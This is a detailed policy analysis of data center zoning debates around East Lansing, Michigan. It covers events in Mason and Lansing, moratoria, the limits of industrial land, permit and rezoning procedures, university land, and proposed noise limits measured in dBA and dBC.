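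Mason first proposed a conditional land transfer, which Michigan's Public Act 425 allows municipalities to arrange. The city would have supplied the utilities and shared the tax revenue with Vevay Township. Stuart said the agreement would also include protections from the repealed ordinance, according to WKAR's *Mason data center proposal seeks conditional land transfer from Vevay Township* (2026). This was a clever way to restore those protections by contract, but it needed the township's consent, and the township board voted unanimously not to discuss it.

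The city then backed the landowner's plan to seek annexation, which would move the land into Mason. Stuart said an earlier agreement between the two governments had marked the area for development and prevented the township from opposing annexation, according to WKAR's *Mason supports annexation of Vevay Township land for data center* (2026). By August 14 the landowner had applied, and the city was waiting for notice from the State Boundary Commission, which reviews such requests, according to Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Tracker*. In September the city seemed less sure that it wanted the land. It agreed to examine whether it could decline the land if the commission approved the request, according to Roth's *Mason to examine whether it can decline annexation* (2026).

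This sequence makes it hard to say that the M-3 ordinance attracted the developer. Companies had been asking about Mason's water and sewer capacity for about a year before February, and the proposal went ahead after the council took away the "welcome mat." But those same inquiries gave some reason for residents' doubts that the ordinance was purely a precaution.

The opponents kept organizing and petitioned for a stricter noise and vibration ordinance. The council adopted it unanimously in June, which kept it off the November ballot. Whipple said the council could then amend the ordinance after a noise specialist reviewed it, whereas the city would have had to wait at least a year to change one that voters had approved. Whipple agreed with several parts but thought others might be exclusionary or lead to arbitrary enforcement. Advocates promised to challenge any amendments, according to WKAR's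 *Mason City Council adopts citizen-initiated noise ordinance with plans to amend* (2026).

Opponents also tried to recall Whipple. The county clerk rejected their petitions because the wording differed from the version election officials had approved, and the group said it would aim for the May 2027 ballot instead. In July, WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026) reported that a separate petition against Councilmember Elaine Ferris had passed an initial inspection.

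By September Whipple was in a group rewriting all of the city's zoning ordinance, according to *Mason working on zoning rewrite before potential data center project* (Roth, 2026). *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated* (Roth, 2026) reports that in October the city put off considering the rewrite until 2027, when new council members will be in office. Almost a year after its first draft, Mason had a new noise ordinance but no zoning rules written for data centers.

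### Deep Green in Lansing

Lansing's dispute began in November 2025, when Deep Green, a British company, proposed a $120 million, 24-megawatt data center on city parking lots near the downtown baseball stadium. The building would have been two stories and 25,000 square feet. Deep Green needed the council to rezone the lots and sell them to the company.

In return, Deep Green offered to pay $1.4 million for the land and supply its waste heat for free to the hot water system of the Lansing Board of Water and Light (BWL), Lansing's city-owned electric and water utility. BWL estimated that using this heat in place of some natural gas would cut carbon emissions by as much as taking 3,000 cars off the road. The company also promised closed-loop cooling and up to $120,000 a year for charities, including a fund that helps people pay their utility bills, according to WKAR's *Lansing delays vote on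 downtown data center planned within city limits* (2025). FOX 47 News' *Deep Green withdraws Lansing data center application* (2026) reported that Mayor Andy Schor, who supported the project, said the company would pay for the infrastructure it needed and had not asked the city for a tax break.

In WKAR's *Lansing planners leave door open for controversial data center*, Deep Green estimated that its data center would bring the city about $800,000 a year in tax revenue. By April, the estimate of the city's total annual revenue from the project had grown to nearly $2 million. The center would need only about 15 people to run it once it opened.

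Some opponents disliked the location. James Blair, a former councilmember, said the city had bought the property for "something spectacular" at the entrance to downtown. Others wanted housing there, though officials said nobody else had made an active proposal for the site. Residents also worried about utility bills and pollution, and several complained that they had too little information.

The power supply gave opponents a stronger argument. The plan included a 16-megawatt fuel cell plant running on natural gas, although a BWL spokesperson had said in November that the data center would fit within the existing grid without new energy sources. Councilmember Deyanira Nevarez-Martinez said the central issue was whether a power plant belonged in a dense downtown near homes and businesses. "My professional opinion is no," she said, according to City Pulse's *No data center in Lansing after Deep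 Green withdraws plans*.

Lansing's Planning Commission recommended against the rezoning and, minutes later, in favor of the land sale. The council was due to vote on both on April 6, but Deep Green withdrew that afternoon without giving a reason. At least three councilmembers opposed the project by then. Councilmember Ryan Kost said the company pulled out "when it was clear they didn't have the support", quoted in FOX 47 News' *Lansing seeks new plans for downtown lot after data center deal fails*.

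Business and labor groups had backed the plan. Steve Purchase, who speaks for a regional carpenters' council, said it was close in size to data centers already operating around Lansing and nothing like a hyperscale campus, according to WKAR's *Proposed data center won't move forward in Lansing as Deep Green withdraws* (2026). The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce said the company had answered every concern in writing and with "legally binding commitments", and called the withdrawal "deeply disappointing".

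The chamber had a financial interest in projects like this one, but its complaint raises a problem for Altmann's theory. Deep Green had accepted closed-loop cooling and other conditions that a strict ordinance might impose, and many people still turned out to oppose it. The company's building was also a tenth of the 250,000-square-foot limit that East Lansing's workgroup suggests for a standard data center, so that limit would not have stopped it. East Lansing's proposed siting rule would have done more, because it would keep data centers out of downtown.

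### Lansing and Meridian Township pause

Kost drafted a moratorium later in April, and Lansing's council passed it 7 to 1 in July. Jason Brown, who represents the union UA Local 333, told the council that a pause made the city look "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that Lansing needed time to write rules but warned that using the pause to exclude data centers would cost the city investment and tax revenue. Kost replied that many communities were also pausing data centers, so a moratorium wouldn't make Lansing stand out as a place to avoid.

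Jeremy Garza, who cast the only vote against, asked why the council was singling out data centers when other companies also caused noise and water problems. His question is a fair challenge to any ordinance written for one industry, including East Lansing's. A city could answer it by regulating noise and water use for everyone, as Mason's residents did with noise.

Some supporters of the moratorium wanted more than a delay. Nicole Keway Biber of the environmental group Clean Water Action listed demands that included money set aside for closure, an environmental impact statement and a ban on new fossil fuel emissions. If these drove developers away, she said, "then good". But Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu said the pause was for drafting regulations and that the city could not guarantee Lansing would stay free of data centers forever, according to Michigan Public.

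Nevarez-Martinez had already proposed legislation that would prohibit data centers in commercial districts and require case-by-case review in industrial ones. This is close to what East Lansing's workgroup proposed in October. The two cities seem to have reached similar conclusions about where to allow data centers, though only Lansing had a downtown proposal to learn from.

Meridian Township, a suburb bordering East Lansing, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium on May 19. It had no data center proposals either. WKAR's *Meridian Township board takes next steps to adopt data center moratorium* reported that the township's supervisor, Scott Hendrickson, thought one unlikely because the township has little suitable industrial land. According to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers*, he still wanted rules ready, with at least as much scrutiny as the township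 gives special use permits for projects that fit no existing category.

Meridian Township staff planned to write a permanent ordinance with the township's attorneys. The six months after the vote ended on November 19, and it is unclear whether the board has finished the rules or used its option to extend the pause. Meridian is the neighbor most like East Lansing, and its pause drew far less anger than the events in Mason, but its board had not yet published any rules that people could object to.

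### Would strict rules satisfy the opponents?

East Lansing is in an easier position than Mason. Nobody has publicly named a site there, and its few industrial parcels are far smaller than the roughly 400 acres proposed in Vevay Township. The workgroup's draft also includes a special use permit, which Mason resident Susan Elliott said was the main thing people there had asked for and would be "a massive change". The draft's noise limits are tighter than Mason's, falling to 45 decibels at night. Altmann's approach has a fair chance of working for residents who wanted Mason to write a better ordinance.

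East Lansing could receive a data center proposal within months, even though there is no known site now. Mason had no proposal in November 2025 but had a hyperscale one by June 2026, and developers have been contacting East Lansing as they once contacted Mason.

East Lansing could also run into Mason's timing problem. If the council adopted its ordinance shortly before the moratorium ends on March 17, and the city's charter allows a similar petition, opponents could suspend the new rules just as the moratorium expired. The city would then have to process applications under the code that its attorney found unclear. Adopting the ordinance in January would leave some time to respond to a petition.

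Strict zoning rules won't satisfy people who want no data center at all. "I don't want any data centers in Mason," Drew Bradford, a resident, said after the Planning Commission's vote in December, and no noise limit or permit hearing would meet that objection. Shawn Sodman, who owns an ice cream shop in Mason, said in February that people may dislike a data center and still have no legal way to keep it out, WKAR reported. A council can be honest with residents about that conflict, but it can't resolve it by rewriting the ordinance.

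The size limit for hyperscale data centers in East Lansing's draft is likely to cause trouble. Residents at the October preview told staff that these centers were too big for the community, yet the workgroup suggested limiting them to 500,000 square feet, more than twice the floor area of the local Meijer superstore, East Lansing Info reported. The planners may see that number as a restriction, but residents could reasonably take it to mean that the city is prepared to approve a hyperscale center. Residents will probably find the shortage of land more reassuring than any limit in the draft, at least until a developer asks the council for a rezoning.

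## Where could a data center be built in East Lansing, and how large could it be?

East Lansing's workgroup wants to allow data centers only in the city's two industrial districts, Manufacturing and Office Industrial Park. Those districts have room for a small data center and perhaps a medium-sized one. A hyperscale center would in practice need land from another district, which the council would first have to rezone.

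### What the industrial districts allow

The June 2022 text of East Lansing's zoning ordinance has an old-fashioned list of uses for the Manufacturing district. It allows bottling works, tin shops, cold storage plants and coal yards, along with warehouses, research laboratories and light manufacturing that isn't "unsightly, odorous, or noisy" (City of East Lansing, 2022).

Mason's staff read their zoning code as classifying a data center as a warehouse. That reading would be hard to defend in East Lansing, where the warehouse clause lists goods such as furniture, machinery and tobacco. A developer might have a stronger case for calling the building a research laboratory. If the planners disagreed, the developer could appeal to the Zoning Board of Appeals, which can place an unlisted use in a comparable category. If the moratorium expired without new rules, that appointed board could decide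 a question the council has spent a year on.

The Office Industrial Park district is meant for offices and laboratories in a "park-like environment". The City of East Lansing's statement of purpose for the district includes "innovative technology", which a data center developer could cite in support of a project, but it also includes new jobs, low density and minimal noise. The jobs goal matters because a project that needs a special use permit must be consistent with its district's purpose, and Deep Green expected to employ only about 15 people in its Lansing building.

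Another rule in that district keeps all of a business's activities inside enclosed buildings, while data centers often have generators and cooling equipment outdoors. Unless the new ordinance deals with these conflicts, it could allow data centers in the district and leave them unable to meet the district's ordinary requirements. (The city has evidently amended the district since 2022, because the older list doesn't mention mass timber production, so some of these details may have changed too.)

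Industrial zoning doesn't guarantee distance from homes. Mills, a planning expert, told WKAR (2026) that Michigan has gone decades without a major push to update zoning for industrial development, and that neighborhoods have since grown up around industrial zones. Bartley thinks the industrial locations "make the most sense", but the workgroup was right to propose examining whether they are suitable.

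### How much building fits on the land

The workgroup's proposed size classes are micro (under 10,000 gross square feet), standard (under 250,000) and hyperscale (under 500,000). At the October preview, a staff member said the local Meijer is 221,000 square feet, East Lansing Info reported, so the largest standard center would be slightly bigger than the store. Even the hyperscale limit is modest by industry standards, at less than a third of the floor area planned for Project Flex in Lyon Township.

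The city's eight industrial parcels total 15 to 20 acres, an average of about 2 to 2.5 acres each. A single-story building of 500,000 square feet would cover 11.5 acres, more than half of that land, before adding setbacks, parking or driveways. A developer would have to buy several adjoining parcels to build it. MSU owns two of the eight, and if those are of average size, the other six total only 11 to 15 acres.

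In the Office Industrial Park district, the City of East Lansing's 2022 text limits total floor area, counting every story, to 40 percent of the lot. On a 2.5-acre lot, that is 43,560 square feet. A developer short of land therefore gains little by building upward, though extra stories leave more ground for parking, since buildings and pavement together may cover only half the lot.

| Floor area | Land under a single-story building | Lot needed under the 40 percent rule |
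|---|---|---|
| 10,000 square feet (micro limit) | 0.2 acres | 0.6 acres, though the minimum lot is 2 |
| 250,000 square feet (standard limit) | 5.7 acres | 14.3 acres |
| 500,000 square feet (hyperscale limit) | 11.5 acres | 28.7 acres |

The biggest hyperscale building would therefore need more land than both districts contain. Even the biggest standard one would need almost all of it.

The Manufacturing district is less restrictive. Its 2022 rules have no limit on floor area, only setbacks of 20 to 30 feet and a height limit of two stories, or four with a special use permit. On a square 2.5-acre parcel, the setbacks leave about 81,000 buildable square feet. A four-story building covering that area would have about 325,000 square feet of floor area, well into the hyperscale class.

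No real project would fill the parcel like that, because it would also need parking, stormwater storage, generators and probably an electrical substation. But if those took up half the buildable ground, a four-story building would still have about 162,000 square feet of floor space, almost three-quarters the size of a Meijer store. The shortage of land is therefore a stronger argument against a campus than against one tall building. It is unclear how many of the eight parcels are in the Manufacturing district, which could matter more than the total acreage.

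The hyperscale class is hard to explain if the city expects to keep its current zoning map, because the class would mostly govern land that the council hasn't yet rezoned. Naming the class might help the city answer a claim of exclusionary zoning, but only a little, since the developer in Saline Township argued that an industrial district with no land in it was worthless.

The workgroup should also specify whether its limits apply to each building or to the whole site. Mattoon, Illinois, paused data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, and the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that hyperscale projects can involve groups of buildings on hundreds of acres. A limit per building would let a developer put up several buildings of 499,000 square feet each on a large rezoned site.

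### Is floor area the right measure?

Berkley, a suburb of Detroit, has a draft ordinance that classifies data centers by floor area, electrical demand and daily water use. Its medium class covers data centers with 10,000 to 200,000 square feet "and/or" a demand of 1 to 30 megawatts. Another class covers accessory data centers, which serve the main business on a site and can't lease space to outsiders. An office's own server room would fall into this class. East Lansing will need a similar exemption to avoid holding a public hearing for every server room.

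The choice of measure matters because a small building can draw a lot of power. Deep Green's plan for Lansing would have put 24 megawatts into 25,000 square feet, or almost one kilowatt per square foot. At that density, a building just under East Lansing's micro limit would draw nearly 10 megawatts. In Georgia, the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) treats a new data center of 10 megawatts as large-scale, though it uses floor area (200,000 square feet) for converted warehouses and industrial buildings. Most data centers are probably less dense than Deep Green's, but "micro" could still be a misleading name.

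At Deep Green's density, a building would reach Berkley's 30 megawatts at about 31,000 square feet, so the 200,000-square-foot figure would hardly matter. Power and floor area will often give conflicting results, so an ordinance that uses both has to specify which one governs.

A planner can check floor area from drawings, and it doesn't change after the building opens, whereas power use can rise sharply if an operator replaces old computers. Floor area is also a good measure of what neighbors will see, but a poor measure of noise, water use and electrical demand. The workgroup plans to regulate noise and cooling directly. The proposal would require a data center to buy its power from BWL but wouldn't limit how much it buys, so a megawatt threshold would be most useful for limiting electrical demand.

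Williamstown Township (2026), also in Ingham County, sorts data centers mainly by type in its draft regulations. Enterprise and edge centers would have one set of rules, while hyperscale, colocation and container centers would need a special use permit. This approach suits container centers, which can pack a lot of equipment into a small space, but it makes disputes over a center's type likely. For example, a company could call its building an enterprise center and later want to lease out half of it.

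### Text amendment, special use permit and rezoning

A developer with a site outside the industrial districts would need a rezoning to make the site eligible, and then a special use permit for the project itself. East Lansing Info treated the two approvals as one when it reported that an applicant "would have to obtain a Special Use Permit to rezone land". A special use permit can't move land into another district.

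The workgroup is drafting a text amendment, which changes the wording of the zoning ordinance but not the zoning map, and doesn't approve or reject any particular project. The Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council normally decides by a majority of its members, which is three votes in East Lansing. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) requires zoning to be based on a plan designed to promote public health, safety and general welfare. That standard is broad, and the council has wide discretion within the limits on exclusionary zoning.

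A special use permit leaves the council much less freedom. The Michigan Legislature requires a city to write its standards into the zoning ordinance and to approve any request that complies with them and with other applicable laws. In East Lansing's 2022 ordinance, the Planning Commission reviews the application and the council makes the decision. (If the council takes no action within 20 days of its hearing, the commission's recommendation stands.)

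An applicant for one of these permits must show that the project meets East Lansing's eight general standards. For example, the use must not harm neighboring properties through excessive noise or vibration, or materially reduce "the economic value of adjacent properties or the city as a whole". The site must also front on a major street, which could disqualify some of the industrial parcels. Words like "excessive" and "materially" leave the council some room for judgment, but it has to explain its decision in written findings, and opposition from residents is not one of the eight standards.

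The council can attach reasonable conditions to a permit, such as requiring a sound wall, if the conditions relate to those standards. The permit requirement that Mason's residents wanted would have let them influence a project but not veto it.

The council has the most freedom over a particular site when it decides a rezoning. A rezoning follows the same basic steps as a text amendment. The City of East Lansing's ordinance lists factors for the council to consider, including whether the change fits the comprehensive plan, whether it would burden public services and whether the new uses would suit the area at least as well as the old ones, but the list is explicitly incomplete. Neighbors also have more power than in a permit case. If the owners of 20 percent of the land within 100 feet of the site, excluding publicly owned land, sign a protest petition, approval requires a two-thirds vote,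 or four of the five council members.

When the council considers a rezoning, it also has to consider every use the new district allows. If it moved a site into the Manufacturing district for a data center and the company then dropped out, the next owner could open a bottling works or a coal yard. State law partly addresses this problem through conditional rezoning, which lets a landowner volunteer to limit how the land is used. If the owner doesn't satisfy the conditions in time, the land returns to its old district. The city may accept such an offer but can't require one.

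For a large data center, the rezoning vote would therefore matter more than the permit vote. A council that had just rezoned land with a data center in mind would struggle to justify rejecting a project that met its written standards. Residents who waited for the permit hearing could find that the council had already made the main decision.

### Why the workgroup rejects approval by right

The workgroup rejects approval by right because it wants residents to have a formal chance to comment on each project, East Lansing Info reported. Without a permit process, no one could add conditions for a particular site, such as one close to a bedroom window.

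The council saw the same problem with housing on the night it adopted the moratorium. A developer needed the city's approval to build above eight stories on the privately owned Bailey Street parking lot. Senior Planner Alycia Reiten and Mayor Altmann discussed what might happen if the city refused. Staff could approve a different building within the height limit without sending it to the council, and that building wouldn't have to meet the city's diverse housing requirement, East Lansing Info reported. Altmann's point was that the council might lose its leverage over whatever was built instead.

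Requiring a special use permit may help neighbors less than it seems. Under the 2022 text, an ordinary site plan in the industrial districts also went to a Planning Commission hearing and a council vote, although the council had to approve any plan that complied with the rules. If that is still the procedure, a special use permit mainly adds tougher standards.

There is also a case for exempting the smallest data centers from hearings, which take applicants time and money. A 5,000-square-foot data center that met strict noise and cooling limits might bother its neighbors less than a car repair shop, which doesn't need a special use permit in the Manufacturing district. Staff could approve micro centers below a certain megawatt limit and send everything else to a hearing. This would follow the two MSU professors' advice to distinguish between scales. The workgroup doesn't seem to have proposed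 this exemption, perhaps because by-right approval did so much damage in Mason.

### The university's land

Michigan State University, the largest landowner in the area, may not be subject to any of these rules. Public universities in Michigan don't need permits or approval from local governments, Ypsilanti Township Supervisor Brenda Stumbo told Planet Detroit (2025). Stumbo was fighting a University of Michigan (U-M) data center at the time, so she had reason to say otherwise. Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* also concedes this and adds that U-M pays no property tax.

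U-M is planning the center with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In March 2026 the university announced the purchase of 124 acres on Textile Road, next to 20 acres it already owned, according to Michigan Public's *U of M purchases 124 acres in Ypsilanti Township as potential site* (2026). Planet Detroit reported that a university vice president told Stumbo about the purchase by text message. In August the university chose that site for the $1.25 billion project and cited its "preferable zoning" among the reasons, according to Michigan Public (2026), although zoning doesn't bind the university.

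The University of Michigan says it is "not building a commercial data center" and describes the project as a research computing center. Residents and township officials object to the project's use of resources and its connection with nuclear weapons. The university says the weapons-related work would be limited to computer modeling for "nuclear stewardship".

The township couldn't use zoning to slow the project. Instead, it passed a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. The local water utility also refused to supply data centers, including this one, for 12 months, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. The university still chose the site despite the water ban.

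MSU could presumably build a data center for its own research in East Lansing. The 2022 text of the city's ordinance puts the campus in a University District, where MSU may use land and buildings "for any purpose necessary or convenient" to running the university. The proposed size limits and permit hearing would not apply to such a project, and the moratorium probably doesn't either. MSU wouldn't have to file an application with the city, so the lack of formal applications there doesn't show whether the university plans to build one.

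A private data center on university land would initially face much stricter zoning than one in the industrial districts. Under the same ordinance, if MSU transfers campus land or stops using it directly for the university, the city's single-family residential restrictions apply until the council rezones it. The two industrial parcels are outside the University District, so a private buyer would get land where the workgroup wants to allow data centers.

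The hard case would be a partnership in which MSU kept the land and a company or federal laboratory paid for the building and used most of the computers. MSU could argue that the work was research and cite U-M's project, and the city could reply that the building mainly served someone else. East Lansing would also have less leverage than Ypsilanti Township's allies had, at least over electricity, because its supplier, BWL, belongs to Lansing.

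## How would the noise limits work?

The workgroup's draft would limit a data center's noise at adjacent property lines to 55 dBA and 65 dBC by day, and to 45 dBA and 55 dBC at night. Both are decibel scales, but dBA discounts low tones, as human hearing does, while dBC counts them almost fully. East Lansing Info compared the daytime dBA limit to the sound of a coffee maker brewing and the nighttime one to a quiet room air conditioner.

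Most of a data center's noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. They run around the clock because the computers do. The closed-loop cooling that the workgroup favors can add to the noise, since it usually needs fans to carry the heat away. Transformers also hum as long as they carry power. Backup generators are louder but run only during outages and tests.

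The night limits matter most because the noise is nearly constant. An operator that gets its cooling equipment down to 45 dBA at night will usually be well under 55 dBA during the day. The daytime limits would matter mainly on hot afternoons, when the equipment runs hardest, and during generator tests.

### Why the draft uses two scales

Decibels are logarithmic, so a small change in a limit can have a large effect. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. A change of 3 decibels is just perceptible and 5 is clearly noticeable, according to *Proposed Data Center Noise Ordinance* (Sevener, 2026), an acoustician's presentation to the Detroit suburb of Wixom.

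A sound meter applies a weighting by adjusting the reading at each frequency, or pitch, measured in hertz (Hz), before adding the readings together. A-weighting subtracts nothing at 1,000 Hz, which is in the range of speech, but about 26 decibels at 63 Hz, a deep hum. It subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 Hz, according to *The thousand-dollar line* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Virginia's noise rules. C-weighting subtracts less than 1 decibel at 63 Hz.

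A steady 60-decibel hum at 63 Hz measures about 34 dBA, which is 11 decibels under East Lansing's nighttime dBA limit. The same hum measures about 59 dBC, which is 4 decibels over the nighttime dBC limit. If the city had only the dBA limit, an operator could raise the hum to 71 decibels, but the dBC limit caps it at about 56.

The dBC scale measures higher-pitched sounds as well as bass. At 1,000 Hz the two scales give the same reading, so the dBA limit is 10 decibels stricter there.

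### Why small parcels make the limits hard to meet

Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance from it doubles. Two equal sources together are 3 decibels louder than one, and four are 6 decibels louder.

Suppose a chiller produces 65 dBA at 40 feet. At 160 feet, where the distance has doubled twice, that falls to 53 dBA. A square parcel of 2.5 acres, about the average for East Lansing's industrial land, is 330 feet on a side, so even equipment at its center would be only 165 feet from the nearest property line. One chiller there would exceed the night limit by 8 decibels. Four would produce about 59 dBA at the property line and exceed the limit by 14 decibels.

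To comply, the operator would have to remove about 96 percent of the sound energy or put the chillers about 800 feet from the line, which the parcel doesn't allow. On the nearly 400 acres near Mason, a developer could put the same four chillers 2,000 feet from the nearest line, and their sound there would be under 40 dBA with no special treatment.

These figures are rough because sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly nearby than sound from a small source, and walls and quieter fans can cut it by many decibels. But a data center in East Lansing would have to pay for quiet equipment, while a rural one could often rely on distance.

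The use of the neighboring land also matters. East Lansing Info's account mentions no separate limit where a data center borders another industrial lot. A January 2025 draft in Prince William County, Virginia, allowed 47 dBA at night in residential districts but 72 in industrial ones (Prince William County, 2025). If East Lansing applied 45 dBA at every property line, a data center would have to be as quiet beside a warehouse as beside a home. That would be hard to justify unless there were homes close behind the warehouse.

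### What neighbors would still hear

Houses block high-pitched sound much better than low-pitched sound. Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a consultant's memo to that county's board, estimates that a wood-frame house with its windows open about two inches blocks 25 decibels at 1,000 Hz, 15 at 63 Hz and only 11 at 31.5 Hz. People indoors therefore hear a rumble, and complaints about low-frequency noise typically come from indoors.

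The firm's principal consultant, David Nelson, measured this in April 2025 near a data center that Amazon Web Services runs beside Great Oak, a neighborhood in the county. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports a steady 55 Hz tone that averaged about 51 decibels outdoors and an estimated 39 indoors, where it was likely audible and potentially annoying. On its own, that tone would measure about 50 dBC outdoors, so it would meet East Lansing's night limit. A 63 Hz hum that just met the limit would be slightly louder indoors, at about 41 decibels. The draft would prevent a lot of noise, but residents could still hear a low hum indoors.

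Nelson Acoustics also forecast how many people would be "highly annoyed", meaning ready to go beyond sporadic individual complaints. The forecast uses a 24-hour average that counts night noise as 10 decibels louder than it is. A constant 55 dBA with moderate bass would highly annoy about 40 percent of suburban neighbors when the noise was new and 25 percent in the long run. Under the consultant's recommended limits, which come to 43 dBA at night, those figures fall to 15 and 10 percent. East Lansing's limits are much closer to the recommended ones than to a constant 55 dBA. The percentages come from general noise standards, though, not from surveys of data center neighbors.

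There is little direct evidence about data center noise. Braxton Boren, who teaches audio technology at American University, told WUSA9, a Washington television station, that "there's not a ton of research" on it. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, found that low-frequency sounds described as inaudible bothered some people living near data centers. People's hearing differs, so a sound that is inaudible to some can bother others. *Analysis of Noise Generated by Wind Turbines*, a 2025 review, notes that hearing thresholds can vary by as much as 20 decibels, and that a slight rise in low-frequency sound can make it much more annoying.

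The research on sleep is stronger, but much of it concerns traffic. A 2022 meta-analysis of 36 studies, which *One Ring to Contain Them all* summarizes, found that road noise multiplied the odds of disturbed sleep by 1.8, railway noise by 2.1 and aircraft noise by 2.3. In *A randomized, double-blind, crossover study of acute low-level night-time road traffic noise*, healthy adults slept on quiet nights and on nights with 30 or 60 bursts of traffic noise. They rated their sleep as less restful on both kinds of noisy night, and their ratings on every other measure of sleep also got worse.

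Traffic noise is a poor guide to how a constant hum affects sleep, because passing cars wake people partly by contrast with the quiet before them. *Pink noise reduces impact of traffic noise on sleep*, a crossover pilot study, is more relevant because it tested continuous sound. Steady pink noise, a soft static with plenty of bass, reduced some of the effects of traffic noise on sleepers. But compared with quiet, it did not improve the overall structure of their sleep, and they rated several aspects of their sleep as worse.

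*Resident-side health information for identifying community noise risks*, however, found no stable link between industrial noise and disturbed sleep in a survey of 451 urban residents, though it did link disturbed sleep to traffic, construction and neighbors' noise. A survey at one point in time can't show cause, and it isn't clear how many of the residents lived near a factory.

Together, the studies give East Lansing good reason to set a stricter limit at night, but they don't show that either 45 dBA or 55 dBC is the right number.

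### How the limits compare

*Zoning Revisions Regarding Data Centers* (2026), a draft that the planning firm McKenna prepared for Williamstown Township in March, instead sets a single limit of 45 dBA Lden at all property lines. Lden is a 24-hour average that normally counts evening sound as 5 decibels louder and night sound as 10 decibels louder. For a steady hum, Lden is about 6 decibels higher than the reading on an ordinary meter, so a data center with constant noise would have to stay near 39 dBA, about 6 decibels below East Lansing's night limit.

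But the township's draft has no dBC limit. A steady 63 Hz hum could reach about 65 decibels there and still comply, compared with 56 in East Lansing. The draft forbids ground vibration that people can feel beyond the property line, but a hum can also reach a bedroom through the air. Williamstown's rule is clearly worse than East Lansing's for rumble, though it is better for fan noise.

Prince William County's Board of County Supervisors adopted its noise rules in October 2025, and they took effect on May 1, 2026. Sevener lists the county's residential limits as 60 dBA and 73 dBC by day, and 55 dBA and 68 dBC at night. East Lansing's night limit for bass is 13 decibels lower than the county's.

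| Place | Day | Night | Adjustment for hums and whines |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Lansing (proposal) | 55 dBA, 65 dBC | 45 dBA, 55 dBC | None reported |
| Wixom (proposal) | 55 dBA, 70 dBC | 45 dBA, 60 dBC | Limits drop by 10 decibels |
| Prince William County (in force) | 60 dBA, 73 dBC | 55 dBA, 68 dBC | Advisory targets by frequency |
| Williamstown Township (draft) | 45 dBA Lden over 24 hours | Same limit | None |

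The county's numbers were a compromise, and people there disagree about whether it was fair. Residents and acousticians had proposed separate daytime and nighttime limits for each of nine frequency bands. According to Turner, the county raised all 18 values by 6 decibels and then made them advisory. A county official had written that data center representatives "understand the ordinance won't impact their business".

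Supervisor Boddye, who sponsored the final version, defends it in *Boddye's Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*. Boddye argues that testing band by band is expensive, complex and open to legal challenge, and that the residents' version would have hurt medical facilities and an ice rink. The argument has some merit, since a limit that the county couldn't defend in court would protect nobody. But it better explains why the county chose a simpler dBC test than why it set the limit so high.

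East Lansing has chosen the simpler test, with much lower limits. Its 55 dBC limit is unusual, but other Michigan communities have similar dBA limits. Sevener lists Canton Township at 55 and 45 dBA, and Kalamazoo and Dearborn at 50 and 45.

The draft may still be too lenient toward pure tones, which annoy people more than a broad rush of air at the same level. Wixom's proposal would lower every limit by 10 decibels for a drone or a screech, which would bring its night limit for a hum to 50 dBC. Most ordinances that address tones use 5 decibels, but Sevener thinks 10 are needed to reduce the annoyance effectively.

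### Could traffic break the limit?

A low limit on bass has a practical problem because roads also produce a lot of it. Nelson found that dBA readings near Great Oak followed the traffic through the day, but dBC readings did so only partly. This suggested that the data center was adding low-frequency noise, apparently 2 to 4 decibels above the traffic in the lowest bands. A single measurement could not separate the data center's noise from the traffic's.

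*Bonneville Ln Sound Monitoring comparison with Great Oaks monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports the same daily rise and fall in noise at a comparison site with no known data center nearby, which supports the finding about traffic.

In *Site Visit Data and Observations*, Nelson (2025) describes one data center whose sound stood out plainly against the road noise and another that could only rarely be distinguished from traffic and aircraft. At a quiet housing development, Nelson detected a slowly pulsing tone near 30 Hz, just below the threshold of hearing, and thought it most likely came from a site with cooling towers a mile away.

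In some places, background noise alone may exceed 55 dBC. Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026) gives 24 hours of measurements beside a small data center in Conyers, Georgia, whose cooling equipment was essentially inaudible at the meters. The midnight frequency bands add up to between 60 and 65 dBC, depending on the meter. Traffic and frogs probably account for much of that, though the equipment may have contributed some bass that nobody noticed. A city that applied East Lansing's limit to these readings without accounting for background noise would have recorded a violation.

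Nelson Acoustics warned Prince William County about the same problem with background noise. The county's January 2025 draft had a night limit of 60 dBC. The consultant advised against setting limits about 5 decibels below the ones he recommended, because the background noise would then equal or exceed the limit at half the places he had measured. East Lansing's 55 dBC limit is roughly that low. The memo says its numbers don't apply elsewhere, and East Lansing's industrial parcels may well be quieter, so someone should measure the background noise there before the council votes.

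The usual remedy is to subtract the background, and decibels don't subtract like ordinary numbers. Nelson Acoustics gives the formula:

source = 10 × log₁₀(10^(total ÷ 10) − 10^)

If the meter reads 57 dBC with the data center running and 53 without it, the data center alone produces about 54.8 dBC, just under the limit. The method works only if the two readings are more than 3 decibels apart. When they are closer, the consultant considers the limit unenforceable, even if residents can hear the hum.

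The available reports don't mention how East Lansing would treat background noise. Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana planners back new data center noise and shutdown rules* (2026) describes how a proposal in Marana, Arizona, would. Applicants would measure existing sound for 24 hours and take the quietest hourly average. If that average exceeded the town's limit, it would become the limit for the site. East Lansing has eight parcels to measure, so it could do this itself before adopting a limit. It would then know whether any data center could comply, and so whether the limit might count as a ban.

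### Who would measure, and when

The workgroup wants independent noise studies before construction, after construction and every year after that, with the city choosing the firm. Williamstown's draft also requires yearly surveys, but the first comes only after 12 months of operation, and both the applicant and the township must approve the firm that does them. East Lansing's version is better on both points. Neighbors shouldn't have to wait a year for the first reading, and a firm that needs the operator's approval has some reason to favor the operator.

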